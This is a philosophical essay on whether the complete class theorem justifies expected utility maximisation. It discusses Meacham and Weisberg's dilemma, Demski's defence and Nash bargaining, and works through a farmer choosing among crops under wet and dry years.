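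Someone who takes preferences as basic can use the tickets to recover some of what Meacham and Weisberg want. Suppose the farmer is indifferent between a bet on rain and a bet on 500 of 1,000 tickets, and between a bet on locusts and a bet on 5 of them. Both facts hold on any scale, so there is a clear sense in which she thinks rain is much more likely than locusts. But they don't show that she compares events using anything like these numbers, so the example of Holmes still stands.

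Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for defenders of representation theorems. If "degree of belief" has its ordinary meaning, we have no evidence that people who satisfied the postulates would have the degrees of belief in the representation, because real people violate the postulates. If we define degrees of belief as whatever numbers the theorem yields, anyone who has them automatically maximises expected utility, so telling her to do so gives her no guidance.

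Those who take preferences as basic usually accept the definition and settle for a weaker conclusion, that a rational agent acts *as if* she maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this gives up on justifying expected utility, since it only restates the requirement that her preferences satisfy the postulates. But the restatement can still be useful, because the farmer might accept every postulate without seeing that her answers about tickets commit her to maize, and the expected utility formula lets her work that out. The formula doesn't give her a new reason to satisfy the postulates or to base her preferences on what she actually believes about the weather.

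### A prior that the farmer doesn't believe

The probabilities from the complete class theorem also need not be the agent's own. Suppose the rainfall records make the farmer 99% sure of a wet year. Rice then has an expected utility of 9.9 and sorghum only 0.1. Yet sorghum is undominated, because no other policy gives her 10 in a dry year. If she plants it, her choice fits any prior that puts the probability of a wet year below 4/11. She doesn't believe any of these priors. We infer them from her choice, and they only rationalise it.

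At even odds, switching from barley to rice would lower her expected utility by half a unit, although barley is dominated and rice isn't.

If the 1% chance of a dry year is a known chance, like the chance that a marked wheel stops in a certain sector, the theorem supports the objection that planting sorghum is foolish. It assumes that she averages over known chances, so wet and dry years would no longer be separate states, and each crop would have a single value. Rice would then dominate sorghum by 9.9 to 0.1. But if the 99% chance of rain is only her degree of belief, the theorem doesn't require her to average with it.

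### If she considers enough states

Adding a year of blight made barley undominated. We can make almost any act undominated by adding a state, even if the act is pointless. Suppose the farmer considers sowing gravel, which is worth 0 in a wet or dry year. We add a state in which a landowner gives a reward worth 10 to anyone who sows gravel, and every crop is worth 0. Nothing else is as good as gravel in that state, so gravel is undominated.

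It is also best for some priors. If wet and dry years are equally likely apart from the new state, gravel beats maize when the landowner's probability q satisfies 10q > 6.5(1 − q), or q above about 0.39. No sensible farmer would think a secret admirer of gravel that likely, but the theorem requires only that some prior, even an absurd one, fits her policy.

This works for policies too. For each forecast and act, we can add a state in which she is certain to hear that forecast and only that act pays off. Any change to her policy makes some act less likely after some forecast, which lowers her expected utility in at least one of the added states. So no policy is dominated, even one that assigns acts to forecasts at random.

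To avoid this, she has to leave out far-fetched states or restrict which priors she will use. Either way, she relies on a judgement about what is likely, which the theorem doesn't supply.

### Demski's defence and Nash bargaining

In *Complete Class*, Demski prefers the theorem to betting arguments and money pumps, though he knows it establishes only that some prior fits. He wants an argument for expected utility to point directly to why it matters. Betting arguments treat belief as willingness to bet, and money pumps treat preference as willingness to pay. Both criticise an agent for what would happen in an imagined game with someone who exploits her, and Demski sees no purely consequentialist reason to change a real decision to fit an imagined one. The complete class theorem instead identifies a better policy for the problem she faces. For example, an adviser can help the farmer by showing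 her that a mixture of rice and maize has a higher expected utility than barley in both kinds of year.

Demski says his position has much in common with that of the economist Charles Manski, who also wants to judge decisions by their actual consequences. But Manski dismisses the complete class theorem as another bad argument.

Demski also tries to remove some of the theorem's assumptions. He sketches a way to drop the independence axiom by treating coin flips as part of the state, and claims that a dominating policy can then correct any violation. Treating coin flips this way is not enough, because each ticket in Allais's gambles is already a state, and neither gamble in either pair dominates the other.

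Demski's defence is strongest as an argument against barley. It doesn't help the farmer choose among rice, maize and sorghum, because each either does better than the other two in some kind of year or is a compromise between them.

Demski also applies the theorem to groups by treating each state as a person. A collective decision is then undominated if no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody, and every undominated decision maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. The first commenter objected that a group may not have used weights to reach its decision. In Nash bargaining, two parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. That outcome is undominated, so it maximises some weighted sum, but the parties didn't use those weights to choose it. The commenter thought the objection also applied to Bayesian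 decision theory, and another participant basically agreed.

The farmer could choose her crop in the same way, by multiplying its utilities in wet and dry years. Maize scores 7 × 6 = 42, barley 24, and rice and sorghum 0, and no random mixture scores more than 42. She plants maize, which fits a prior probability of a wet year between 4/11 and 2/3. If a new road then made every wet-year harvest worth four times as much to her, all the products would be four times as large and she would still plant maize. But maize would now be worth (28, 6), rice (40, 0) and sorghum (0, 10), so maize would fit only a prior between 1/8 and 1/3. No single prior fits both choices, although each is undominated and the road gives her no evidence about the weather. With any prior that fitted her first choice, she would have switched to rice.

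A defender of fixed weights can reply that the two choices together are dominated. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the road opens, and she has to make one plan for both cases. Always planting maize has expected utilities of (17.5, 6). She would get (17.7, 6.1) if she planted sorghum with probability 0.8 and maize with probability 0.2 when the road stays closed, and rice or maize with equal probability when it opens. So the theorem requires her to use the same weights throughout a single plan. But she could still choose the plan whose two expected utilities have the largest product. That plan would be undominated and would fit some prior, which she would again discover only afterwards.

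### Whether the theorem supplies the missing guidance

The complete class theorem starts from utilities, as Peterson and Easwaran do, but it doesn't provide the justification they found missing for choosing a prior, updating it on the evidence and maximising expected utility. It shows that this procedure is safe, in that the resulting policy is undominated if the farmer's prior gives every state a positive probability. But she could use other procedures that are just as safe, such as multiplying utilities or drawing lots between rice and maize.

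Peterson and Easwaran wanted a reason to choose the crop that does best according to the farmer's own beliefs, but the complete class theorem doesn't use those beliefs. Her undominated policy maximises a weighted sum of her utilities in wet and dry years, and the theorem doesn't specify the weights. Peterson's axioms set them equal to her probabilities. If she is 99% sure of a wet year, she would then have to gain 990 in a dry year to make up for losing 10 in a wet one, and switching from rice to sorghum gains her only 10 in a dry year. A farmer who rejects Peterson's trade-off principle can refuse that rate of exchange, and the complete class theorem gives her no reason to accept it.
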